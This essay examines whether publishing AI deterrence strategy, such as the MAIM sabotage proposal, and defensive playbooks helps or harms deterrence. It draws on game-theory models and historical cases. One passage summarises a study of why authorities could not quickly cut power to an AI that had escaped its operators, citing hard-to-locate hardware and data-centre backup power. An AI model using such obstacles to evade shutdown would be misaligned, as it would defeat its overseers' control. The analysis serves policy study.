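# Whether publishing AI strategy and defensive playbooks weakens deterrence

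## What is published, and what deterrence needs a rival to know

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act, by making the expected consequences too severe or the chance of failure too high. In the past two years think tanks, AI companies and governments have applied the idea to artificial intelligence, and much of their work is public, so a rival's intelligence service can read it. Some publications set out how a state might stop a rival from building a dangerously powerful AI system, if necessary by sabotage. Others list weak points in AI systems, or in the infrastructure that depends on them, and advise their owners on how to protect them. Strategists disagree about whether publishing this work weakens deterrence, and the answer depends a good deal on what is published and who publishes it.

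### The MAIM proposal

Much of the argument concerns a plan that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put forward in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March of that year. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might dominate all others, or might build it carelessly, lose control of it and endanger everyone. Since rivals stand to lose either way, Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and to do so if they must. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The threat alone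 might be enough to deter such projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarised the paper for general readers.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which any nuclear attack would have brought a devastating reply. The likeness is loose, because MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it is complete rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to the proposal's critics, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also expect less of MAIM than nuclear deterrence has delivered. They hope it will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

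*Superintelligence Strategy* includes a drawing of an escalation ladder, which ranks the possible responses in a confrontation from mild to severe. The ladder starts with espionage and then crosses four thresholds: covert sabotage, overt sabotage, kinetic attack (physical force against AI facilities), and broader hostilities against other things the rival values. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critical analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), such a ladder gives the target a chance to back down before the worst happens and lets the deterrer find out whether mild measures suffice before trying harsher ones.

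Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks on anyone. They say states will consider sabotage anyway and present the ladder as a way to make it more predictable, so they want the readiness to sabotage to be "common knowledge" among the powers concerned.

Yet "Superintelligence Strategy" also advises states to enlarge their means of sabotage, many of which work best unseen. An appendix measures MAIM by counting zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. A stock of zero-days works only while the rival does not know enough to counter it. A rival that learns where a flaw lies can counter it, perhaps with a routine update. A state can therefore reveal that it holds zero-days, but it cannot reveal which ones and expect to keep them. This creates a tension within the paper, which calls for a threat that every power understands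 and tools that no rival has examined.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, leaves open whether countries should communicate their escalation ladders to each other. It includes the question of how they can do so, "insofar as this is desirable".

### What a rival has to believe

A state weighing a forbidden project compares two prospects, going ahead and holding back. Schaub (2009) states the condition for deterrence in terms of expected value: the threat must make defiance worth less to the adversary than compliance. In simple notation, deterrence succeeds when

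*p* × *B* − *C* < *H*

Here *p* is the chance that the project succeeds, *B* the benefit if it does, *C* the losses that others will impose in response, and *H* the value of holding back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values success at 100, puts its chances at 60 per cent, expects losses of 10 and values holding back at 30. Going ahead is worth 50, so the state goes ahead. A rival could change that decision by convincing the state either that sabotage would cut its chance of success to 30 per cent or that retaliation would raise its losses to 40. Either belief would lower the value of going ahead to 20, which is less than the value of holding back.

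Deterrence by denial convinces a rival that an act will fail. For example, arming a threatened ally makes an invasion look less likely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment convinces the rival that it will end up worse off even if the act succeeds, as when a group of countries threatens an invader with economic sanctions. MAIM relies mainly on denial, because its lower thresholds all involve damage to the AI project itself. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state, and observes that broader hostilities would be punishment rather than denial.

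Every quantity in the formula is the rival's own estimate. Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018) write in *What Deters and Why*, a study that the research organisation RAND prepared for the US Army, that the value of a deterrer's measures "depends entirely on their effect on the perceptions" of the state considering aggression. If a state secretly acquires the means to wreck the project in the example, its rival still believes in a 60 per cent chance of success and goes ahead. Even if the sabotage later stops the project, deterrence will have failed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to MAIM, which can slow AI development only if the main parties believe that pressing on carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation.

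The value of holding back, *H*, is easy to overlook. Mazarr and colleagues found that desperation over threats to security or status seems to drive aggression more often than opportunism does. In their example, the Soviet leaders who invaded Afghanistan in 1979 played down the risks of attacking because they were preoccupied with the risks of not attacking. A published strategy can also change *H*. If a government reads a rival's plans as a scheme to keep it permanently weak, holding back will look worse, and the same threat will deter it less.

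A red line is an act that a state or alliance has said would trigger a response. For NATO members, an armed attack on any one of them is a red line. Credibility is the rival's belief that the deterrer can and will carry out its threat. Stationing troops on an ally's soil makes a promise to defend that ally more credible because it shows that the promise is backed by action. Some states prefer strategic ambiguity, deliberately leaving unclear when or how they would respond. The United States has long taken this approach to a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan.

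MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The deterrer must communicate its red line clearly, and the rival must believe that the deterrer is able and willing to carry out its threat. A public statement can help with all three. The deterrer must also be able to monitor the red line, and the rival must have no way to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it. Publication could undermine these two conditions if it teaches the rival which activities to disguise. The other two are that the threat outweighs the rival's expected gains and that the rival responds to incentives.

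History gives some support to stating intentions clearly. Mazarr and colleagues examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries, and they identified no failure where it had been entirely clear about its interests and intent. But deterrence also succeeded in some cases where the American message was limited or ambiguous, so clarity was not always necessary. The study covers large conventional attacks, not hidden sabotage of research projects, and the clarity it measures concerns what the United States would defend and how it would respond, not how its weapons work. Military writers have long seen a need to balance clarity against the risk of provocation. *On Deterrence* (Seaton, Gardner and Porter, 1980) discussed publicity, clarity of intent and nonprovocation as principles of deterrence.

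### Why common knowledge is more than shared knowledge

Something is common knowledge when each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. When one of them says it aloud, each student learns that the others know, and that they know she knows.

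Such an announcement can change what people do even when it tells nobody a new fact. In another example from the encyclopedia, diners at a picnic can see each other's faces but not their own, and two of them have sauce on their faces. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face. Both messy diners already knew this much, because each could see the other. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her face at the first ring. The other did not, so each concludes that she is messy too, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement neither could have drawn that conclusion, because neither could have been sure the other knew that anyone was messy.

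Two states might be in a similar position, each privately suspecting that the other could disable its largest AI projects and would be willing to try. As long as neither has said so, each can hope that the other has not thought it through, or has not noticed how exposed its own projects are. A government might then press on with a dangerous project, believing the other side will not object, or mistake a limited act of sabotage for the opening of a war. Open statements make these mistakes less likely. A few layers of each side knowing what the other knows would probably be enough for deterrence, though philosophers have questioned whether anyone attains common knowledge in its strict, endless form.

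What becomes common knowledge depends on what is announced. Since March 2025, analysts in Washington and Beijing have been able to read that states might sabotage each other's AI projects, and each side can assume the other has read it. That makes the idea of MAIM close to common knowledge among specialists. But Hendrycks and colleagues asked for common knowledge of readiness to act on the idea, and publishing it does not establish that for any particular government.

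### Five levels of disclosure

"Publishing a strategy" can therefore mean several things, and arguments about it become confused when one writer means a declared red line and another means working attack software. It helps to separate five levels of disclosure by what a reader learns.

Some publications reveal little more than that a capability exists. On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that research at AI companies had led to "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems" (quoted in Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #87*). A foreign government reading that sentence learns that AI can now find weaknesses in codes that people rely on, but not which codes or how to break them.

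The next level is thresholds, the circumstances in which a state would use a capability. A red line is the sharpest kind. The red line Hendrycks and Khoja name for MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors. They contrast this with a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a term they consider too vague to shape anyone's expectations. Disclosing a threshold gives away no technique, but a rival learns which activity will attract attention and may want to conceal that activity or stop just short of it.

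A publication can also reveal the range of responses a state might consider. The MAIM ladder, for example, shows that covert sabotage might come before physical attack and that the confrontation could spread beyond AI, but it does not explain how a state would carry out any of these steps.

Some publications describe a country's own weaknesses. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could cut off electricity to stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. Two of the five obstacles it identifies are the difficulty of finding the hardware the system runs on and the backup power at data centres, which kept sites running after they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Publishing these findings informs both those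 who had counted on cutting the power as a last resort and those who might benefit if it failed.

Defensive playbooks, which are published guides to protecting AI systems, also belong here because they usually list the ways attackers can get at those systems. RAND's guide to securing model weights against theft is an example. Broader agendas for resilience raise the same issue. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than its operators can safeguard it. Strategy papers can also disclose weaknesses in passing. Hendrycks and Khoja, to show that sabotage is feasible, describe security as "remarkably lax" at most AI laboratories, including those in their own country.

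The last level is the working method, which gives the reader the capability itself or instructions good enough to reproduce it. The clearest AI example is the open release of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and modify the model. Hendrycks and colleagues rightly call such releases irreversible, since a developer cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded, even if it takes the model off its own servers.

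A government can disclose information at one of these levels without disclosing it at the others. It could declare a red line without revealing any of its options, or admit a weakness without mentioning any threat. The formula for deterrence requires a rival to believe that a working method exists and that the deterrer would use it, but the rival doesn't have to know the method. But a rival may not believe a bare assertion, and the proof most likely to convince it may also show it what to fix.

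### Who publishes

A statement that a country will respond to some act carries more weight from its government than from a private author. The government stakes its reputation on responding, and it can back the statement with actions that no author can take. Mazarr and colleagues found that the United States usually reinforced its commitments with alliances, repeated promises from senior officials, military exercises and at least symbolic deployments of troops. These actions give a rival evidence of American will beyond the wording of the commitment.

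A paper by an outside author doesn't commit anyone to act on it. The title page of Colgan and colleagues' paper carries a notice that its views are solely those of its authors and do not imply endorsement even by the lead author's university. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise carries no endorsement from the US government. However clearly it sets out its escalation ladder, no president has promised to follow it, so a rival that dismissed the paper would not be defying a threat that any president had made.

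But a foreign planner who had never considered an AI project as a target for sabotage, or a power supply as a weak link in an emergency plan, can learn of the possibility from a professor as easily as from a minister. An outside paper may therefore give a rival the information that an official disclosure would, while giving the deterrer little of the credibility. Foreign readers may also suspect that a paper by a former head of Google and the head of a company with defence contracts reflects thinking inside the government, whether or not it does.

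AI companies fall somewhere in between. They cannot commit a state to act, but they often know of a dangerous capability before any government does, because they built the system that has it. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Anthropic had found nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model by March 2026. In April the company announced Project Glasswing to try to head off the resulting cybersecurity crisis. An announcement like this warns defenders, but rival laboratories also learn from it that such a model is possible.

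Governments both publish and withhold information, sometimes about the same policy. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems, but *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that it had decided not to release the framework publicly. Rivals and American researchers learned that the framework existed, but the researchers had no public text to check for mistakes.

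### Four positions and three questions of fact

Views on these trade-offs tend towards one of four positions. Advocates of secrecy argue that rivals learn from publications what to copy, hide and fix, so a state should keep its plans and capabilities to itself. Advocates of publicity answer that a threat cannot deter a rival who does not know about it, so a state should make its red lines and readiness plain. A third group defends open debate because they believe only public argument can expose errors in a strategy and make its rules legitimate to the people who must live under them. Supporters of selective disclosure would reveal enough about a capability to make the threat believable, but hide the method behind it.

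This disagreement is partly about values, such as how much say the public should have over plans that could start a war, but much of it depends on three questions of fact. One is whether rivals learn anything from publications that they would not have known anyway. Specialists call this uplift, meaning what a reader can do only because of a publication. If capable states had already worked out everything in *Superintelligence Strategy* for themselves, keeping it secret would have protected very little.

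The second question is whether disclosing a weakness helps defenders before it helps attackers, which depends on how quickly each side can act on it. Defenders can repair some flaws within days, but other repairs require changing a law or rebuilding a data centre. The third question is whether publishing a strategy restrains rivals or provokes them. An escalation ladder meant to make a crisis more predictable could persuade a foreign government to avoid the most dangerous kinds of AI research, or to move that research somewhere hidden.

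## The case for secrecy: publication shows rivals what to copy, hide and fix

When a government publishes a plan for deterring dangerous AI projects, it hopes its rivals will hold back, but advocates of secrecy expect them to prepare instead. A rival might copy the plan, protect the projects it threatens, or learn which activities to hide. Published lists of weaknesses in AI security carry similar risks. A publication can cause one of these harms without causing the others.

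### Ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classes specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, as a data hazard. A general idea can also be hazardous without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. Bostrom writes that the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be enough guidance for a well-prepared developer.

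An attention hazard arises when a writer draws notice to something already public. An adversary looking for a way to do harm has too many options to investigate them all, so a defender who publishes a careful study of its own greatest vulnerabilities does part of the adversary's search. Bostrom also describes template hazards, in which people or organisations imitate an example; signalling hazards, in which communicating reveals something about the communicator; and evocation hazards, in which vivid wording stirs up feelings that a dry account would not.

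*Superintelligence Strategy* contains no working method of sabotage, so it poses little data hazard. But another government could adopt its escalation ladder as a template, and a government that had fallen behind would gain the most from doing so. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney assume that the United States leads in AI and that China therefore has the incentive to threaten sabotage. If they are right, an American plan for disabling the leader's AI projects is most useful to China. Bostrom similarly suggests that the United States might do well not to aggressively develop weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, because it depends on electronics more than its adversaries do.

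Capable states had probably thought of all this already. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence officers need little reason to spy on a rival's AI projects, and military hackers need little reason to prepare attacks on its data centres, since such work is their job even in calm times. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, has summarised the literature on information hazards, including a test of how "counterfactually rare" a piece of information is, meaning how few other people have discovered it or soon will. The idea that an enemy's data centre might make a good target is not rare among military planners.

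Amateurs may be less likely to come up with such ideas themselves. One contributor to that literature observes that a typical terrorist is not a mastermind and may learn from others an idea that seems obvious to an expert. Another cites the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible but which people began to copy once it was publicised. A terrorist group could not carry out most of the steps on MAIM's ladder even after reading about them, but it might well use a published list of weaknesses. Idea and attention hazards therefore count more heavily against publishing detailed defensive playbooks than against publishing MAIM.

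Trying to suppress an idea can also make it more attractive. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An adversary who notices a government is hiding something may conclude it is worth finding. Nobody knows how often this happens, because successful suppression leaves no famous examples. The danger is smaller for an author who decides not to write a paper than for a government that tries to withdraw one.

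### Countermeasures

A rival that reads MAIM's ladder can look for a way to defeat each measure a deterrer might take. It can bury its data centres to protect them from physical attack, disconnect them from outside networks to protect them from hacking, and spread its computing over many sites so that losing one matters less. In the formula for deterrence, each of these steps raises *p*, the rival's estimate of its chance of success, and so weakens the deterrent effect of threatened sabotage.

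Wildeford and Delaney worked through much of this in public. They mention underground facilities and distributed computing as ways for a project to escape attack. They also sketch an alternative policy in which the United States would harden its AI projects, make their progress hard for an enemy to judge, and commit in advance to massive retaliation. If two American analysts could derive that policy from the published proposal, Chinese analysts could derive their own version.

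Some countermeasures do work. When Iranian hackers attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, they reached 30,000 workstations but did not harm the company's critical infrastructure, which ran on isolated networks. But isolation is not a complete defence. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, got into the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz without an internet connection.

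Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the data centres used for the most advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Burial also wouldn't protect the supply chains for the most advanced chips, which they think powerful states could block for months or years. They argue that protecting a project against all these threats would take so much time and effort that the project would become much less competitive. A state that did so anyway would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions", and they could respond.

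These are good reasons to think protection is slow and expensive. But a rival facing a slow job has reason to start early, and a strategy published years before a crisis gives it time to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja also limit their claim about cost to the near term. The deterrer still benefits when a rival puts money and years into protection, because the rival then has less of both for AI. Even successful countermeasures can therefore help if the deterrer's aim is to delay a bid for dominance.

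### When to use a capability that may not last

Countermeasures also affect when the deterrer acts, because a state that expects its means of sabotage to stop working has a reason to use them soon. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a state knows how to exploit a weakness in a target's computers and must decide when to do it. Each year the state learns the current stakes, *s*, which is what it would gain by acting now. It knows how likely various stakes are in future years, but not when they will arise.

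Two probabilities describe the capability. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state waits. A discount factor, *w*, allows for the fact that a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today. The value of the capability, *V*, is then

*V* = E[max(*s* + *wSV*, *wPV*)]

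The first quantity inside the brackets is the value of acting, which consists of the current stakes plus the discounted value of perhaps still having the capability next year. The second is the value of waiting. The state chooses whichever is larger, and E denotes the average over all the stakes that might arise. Acting is the better choice when

*s* > *wV*(*P* − *S*)

High persistence encourages a state to wait, because the capability will probably still be there when something more important comes up. But a state has little reason to save a capability with high stealth, since it can use it again and again.

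An invented example shows what publication might do. As in one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year, and *w* is 0.9. The capability works only once, so *S* is 0, and its persistence is 0.9. If the holder acts on a roll of 4, 5 or 6, the equation becomes *V* = 2.5 + 0.405*V*, which gives a value of about 4.20. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 4.20, or about 3.40. That is more than a roll of 3 and less than a roll of 4, so the holder is right to act at 4 or above.

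Now suppose the rival reads a published strategy and tightens its security, which cuts persistence to 0.5. Waiting becomes so unattractive that the holder does best to act on anything but a 1.

| | Persistence 0.9 | Persistence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the capability | 4.20 | 3.60 |
| Value of waiting | 3.40 | 1.62 |
| Lowest stakes at which the holder acts | 4 | 2 |
| Chance of acting in a year, if the capability still works | 50% | 83% |
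| Average stakes when the holder acts | 5 | 4 |

Publication has reduced the capability's value to its holder by about a seventh and made the holder more willing to use it when the stakes are smaller. The chance that the holder will use the capability before it expires is about 91 per cent with or without publication, so with these numbers publication affects when and why the holder acts more than whether it acts. Axelrod and Iliev's own calculations assume that using a capability halves its chance of surviving the year. On that assumption, the same fall in persistence lowers the value from 6.52 to 4.52 and the threshold for action from 3 to 2.

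A general strategy paper identifies no particular flaw, so it could lower persistence only indirectly. Axelrod and Iliev note that persistence depends on how vigilant the target is, and a government that reads of plans to sabotage its data centres may well search them for weaknesses. A deterrer that expects this has a motive to strike before the search, perhaps in a dispute it would otherwise have let pass. Axelrod and Iliev think Stuxnet fits this pattern. It depended on four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low, and its makers apparently used it as soon as they could. It temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz.

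The argument fails if the target does not act on what it reads, as often happens. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study which found that users had still not repaired about 30 per cent of disclosed software flaws after a month. They also discuss rare earths, materials that electronics manufacturers need. In 2010 China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports, and other countries had willingly closed their own mines and bought the cheaper Chinese product. That September, China halted its exports during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere only after this cut-off, although their dependence had never been a secret.

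The model also counts only what a state gains by using its capability. If the threat of sabotage alone keeps a rival from starting a dangerous project, *V* does not increase, even though preventing such projects is the whole purpose of deterrence. The model does not cover two states that can each exploit the other's weaknesses, an extension that Axelrod and Iliev leave to future research. It can be used to show that publication has a drawback, but not to weigh that drawback against what publication might achieve.

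Persistence may be falling for reasons unrelated to strategy papers. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that, over three years, people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the hundreds of flaws found in two popular web browsers, which implies a persistence close to 1. They predicted that persistence would fall as more people searched for flaws, and that states would then use their capabilities sooner. AI systems that can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos greatly increase the amount of searching. A state loses less by announcing that it has zero-days if they will soon be discovered anyway.

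### Evasion and concealment

Publishing a red line shows rivals how far they can go without a response. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem" in MAIM. AI development advances gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so a state can keep moving forward without ever taking a step that seems worth a war. MAIM's published red line may be open to this tactic because it forbids an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research, but not today's AI-assisted research. A government could keep a few scientists on hand to approve whatever the systems proposed and claim that the research was only AI-assisted.

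A rival can also hide the evidence that it has crossed a line. MAIM requires each state to see how close the other is to superintelligence, but Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either can (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025). Hendrycks and colleagues stress signs such as computing power, chips and data centres, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could produce a leap that none of these would show. Arnold's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to build than comparable American models, and senior officials in Washington said they were surprised.

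Arnold also thinks the pace and spread of AI development make spying harder. A breakthrough could come and go before an intelligence service understood it. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. Spying may also raise tensions, because an agent in a position to monitor a rival's progress could steal its work.

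Poor observation leads to two kinds of mistake, false positives and false negatives. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, but China is only setting up a national cloud computing service. A false negative would mean missing a real bid until it was too late. Because a false negative could be fatal, a frightened government may prefer to risk a false positive. Its rival knows this and may decide to strike first.

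Arnold wants states to watch a wider range of indicators and set clear thresholds for action. He does not conclude that they should keep quiet, but his argument is useful to advocates of secrecy. He expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, and a state that could read a published list of the indicators its rivals watch would know what to falsify.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and respond. Frontier projects also need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, which is hard to hide. Governments already know, without reading a strategy paper, that satellites can photograph the large buildings that house it.

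Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line must be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies. Bostrom's concept of commitment hazard gives one reason why vagueness can help. A nuclear power can credibly threaten to start a crisis that might get out of control, even if nobody would believe a threat to launch its missiles outright. But the threat works only while people are unsure how leaders would behave in the crisis, so information that settled this would weaken it. This answer to the problem of evasion concedes part of the case for secrecy, since the deterrer announces that a line exists but hides its exact position. Vagueness also makes honest misjudgements more likely, which was Arnold's concern.

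### Reading between the lines

A careful reader can sometimes infer the unstated factual beliefs behind a strategy. For example, one proposal for keeping MAIM stable is to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill civilians. If a government adopted that policy, its rivals could infer that it took the prospect of physical attack seriously. They might also wonder whether it doubted that hacking alone would be enough. Rivals can infer less from a paper by outsiders, who may know nothing of the government's plans.

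People sometimes illustrate this danger with the American Space Shuttle. In the usual story, Soviet analysts worked out that the Shuttle could not save money as the Americans claimed, and concluded that it must have a secret purpose. The Soviet Union then built its own shuttle, Buran, so as not to be left behind. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* supports much of this story. The country's leading space research institute calculated that the Shuttle would save nothing. Its director later recalled that the Americans planned to bring 820 tons a year back from orbit, having previously brought back nothing, and that this "clearly had a focused military goal". The decree that approved Buran in February 1976 listed countering the adversary's military use of space as its first objective.

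But the analysts inferred a purpose that the Shuttle did not have. The institute thought it would carry experimental laser and particle-beam weapons into orbit for testing. Two mathematicians elsewhere concluded that it could dive towards Moscow and release a nuclear bomb. The Space Review's *Target Moscow* traces their reasoning to open American and Russian publications, some of which they misread. They relied on an inaccurate translation of a report to Congress, which described the Defense Department as the Shuttle's main future user instead of an important one. They also saw a threat to Moscow in mission plans that NASA had designed to avoid Soviet territory. Veterans of the Soviet programme later said this study led to the decision to build Buran, but the mathematicians' director signed it more than a month after the decree authorising the project.

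The Americans who made the cost case for the Shuttle had deceived themselves, so it concealed no secret. The episode supports the claim that rivals study published plans for hidden meanings and may spend heavily on what they think they have found, but it gives no reason to expect that they will find the truth. Secrecy probably would not have helped, since the Soviet analysts would have had even less to set against their suspicions. More openness might not have helped either. There was plenty of public evidence that the Shuttle was mainly a civilian project, but the two mathematicians treated its civilian missions as a "good cover" for the military ones. A suspicious reader in Beijing could likewise treat an American paper about mutual sabotage as cover for a plan to sabotage only China.

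### Predictions that help to fulfil themselves

A prediction about how states will behave can help to bring that behaviour about. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "is the default", whether or not anyone advises it, but they also recommend it and explain how to maintain it. Wildeford and Delaney complain that a reader cannot tell whether the paper describes how the world will work or how it should. One commenter on their article defended the paper but conceded that it could have been clearer. The commenter took it to state as fact that states can cripple each other's large AI projects, and to recommend that they preserve this mutual vulnerability as technology changes.

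The confusion could have practical effects. Suppose a defence ministry reads in a prominent paper that foreign powers will sabotage its country's largest AI projects. It prepares sabotage of its own and puts more guards on its data centres. The foreign powers had planned no sabotage, but they notice these preparations, take them as evidence that the prediction was right, and begin to prepare too. They would be giving up a valuable norm. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments currently regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think norms should become more accepting of efforts to disrupt a rival's superintelligence project.

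They answer the charge of self-fulfilment by saying that governments were already moving towards sabotage. Many American security analysts understand what is at stake, they say, and it would be a mistake to assume that Chinese analysts do not. On this view, states would have made their preparations without the paper, which adds only advice on keeping them under control. That defence is reasonable if the premise is true, but Wildeford and Delaney doubt it because they think leaders may not recognise superintelligence as a decisive threat, or may not be sure enough of the threat to risk a war.

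Deterrence is also partly self-fulfilling. A rival that expects a response holds back, so the deterrer never has to respond. Advocates of publicity want MAIM to work this way. Their critics fear that governments will adopt the sabotage more readily than the restraint.

### Whether a secret would keep

Keeping a strategy secret is worthwhile only if the secret lasts, and some secrets are short-lived. In November 2012 the US government adopted Presidential Policy Directive 20, a top-secret policy on cyber operations. Edward Snowden leaked it, and by July 2013 anyone could read it on the Federation of American Scientists' website. AI companies are probably less secure than governments. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American AI model if it wanted to. If so, it could presumably also steal a memo about the model's weaknesses.

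Private authors face a different difficulty, because none of them controls what the others publish. If twenty analysts have the same idea and nineteen decide that it is too dangerous to publish, the twentieth, who worries least, can still publish it. Writers on information hazards call this the unilateralist's curse. One of the contributors whom Nonlinear summarises replies that delay is usually worthwhile even so, because authors can publish later but can't take back what they have published.

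The value of delaying publication depends on what the delay protects. Axelrod and Iliev cite an estimate that attacks using zero-days last 312 days on average, so keeping a particular flaw secret for a year could cover most of its useful life. A delay would do much less to protect MAIM, an idea that can be stated in one sentence.

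## The case for publicity: a threat that is not known cannot deter

Advocates of publicity can accept that a rival may prepare against a threat it has read about, but they argue that a rival who has never heard of the threat will not be deterred by it. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) is a classic work on deterrence, wrote that a state must intend to respond and must also communicate that intention persuasively.

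Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) makes the same point as a joke. A rogue American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has just finished a Doomsday Machine, which will automatically wipe out life on Earth if anyone attacks with nuclear weapons. Dr. Strangelove, the American president's science adviser, protests that the whole point of such a machine "is lost if you keep it a secret", and the ambassador replies that his government was going to announce it on Monday.

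*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) cites this scene and distinguishes between winning and warning. Secrecy often helps a state win a fight, because an enemy cannot prepare for what it does not expect. But a state that wants to warn an enemy off has to let it know what would happen. Before Pearl Harbor, Japan could not tell the United States what its navy could do, because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet and gone on alert. Secrecy made the attack more effective, but it could not make the United States more cautious beforehand.

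### How private information and bluffing lead to war

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both the costs of war. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each state $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), and both would do better with any division that gives each more than $30.

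Now suppose that each state is sure it would win. Each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much. More generally, if one state puts its own chance of victory at *a* and the other puts its own at *b*, they can find a settlement only when

(100*a* − 20) + (100*b* − 20) ≤ 100, or *a* + *b* ≤ 1.4

If both sides estimated their chances of winning accurately, the estimates would add up to 1. The costs of war mean that they can be somewhat overconfident and still find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. If they are more overconfident than that, no settlement is acceptable to both, even though both will regret the war.

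States can disagree this badly because each has private information about its own forces and its willingness to fight. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know. But each wants a larger share of the $100, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. It may also have reasons to understate its strength, such as preserving a surprise attack or not looking like the aggressor. Each knows the other has these incentives, so it discounts what the other says.

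Fearon uses a simple model to show why talk alone does little to deter. One state decides how much disputed territory to seize, and the other decides whether to fight over it. Before the seizure, the threatened state can announce which territory it would defend. If announcing carries no penalty, a state that would never fight has reason to make the same threat as one that would. The aggressor therefore learns nothing from the announcement and seizes as much as it would have without one, so the risk of war stays the same.

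Fearon describes a similar case in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not accept Austrian military action against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had predicted three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. The German chancellor was hiding how strongly he supported Austria, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may not have understood until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. By then Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

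A threat is easier to believe if a bluffer would lose more than it gained by making it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 10 if its rival believes it will fight. A state that means to fight loses 5 by moving troops to the border, but a bluffing state loses 15 because it will have to bring them home in embarrassment. Only the determined state gains from moving its troops, so the rival can take the move seriously. Fearon's list of costly signals includes building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making promises that leaders would be punished at home for breaking. Some of these signals work because they create a real danger of war, so a state that only meant to show it would fight may end up fighting.

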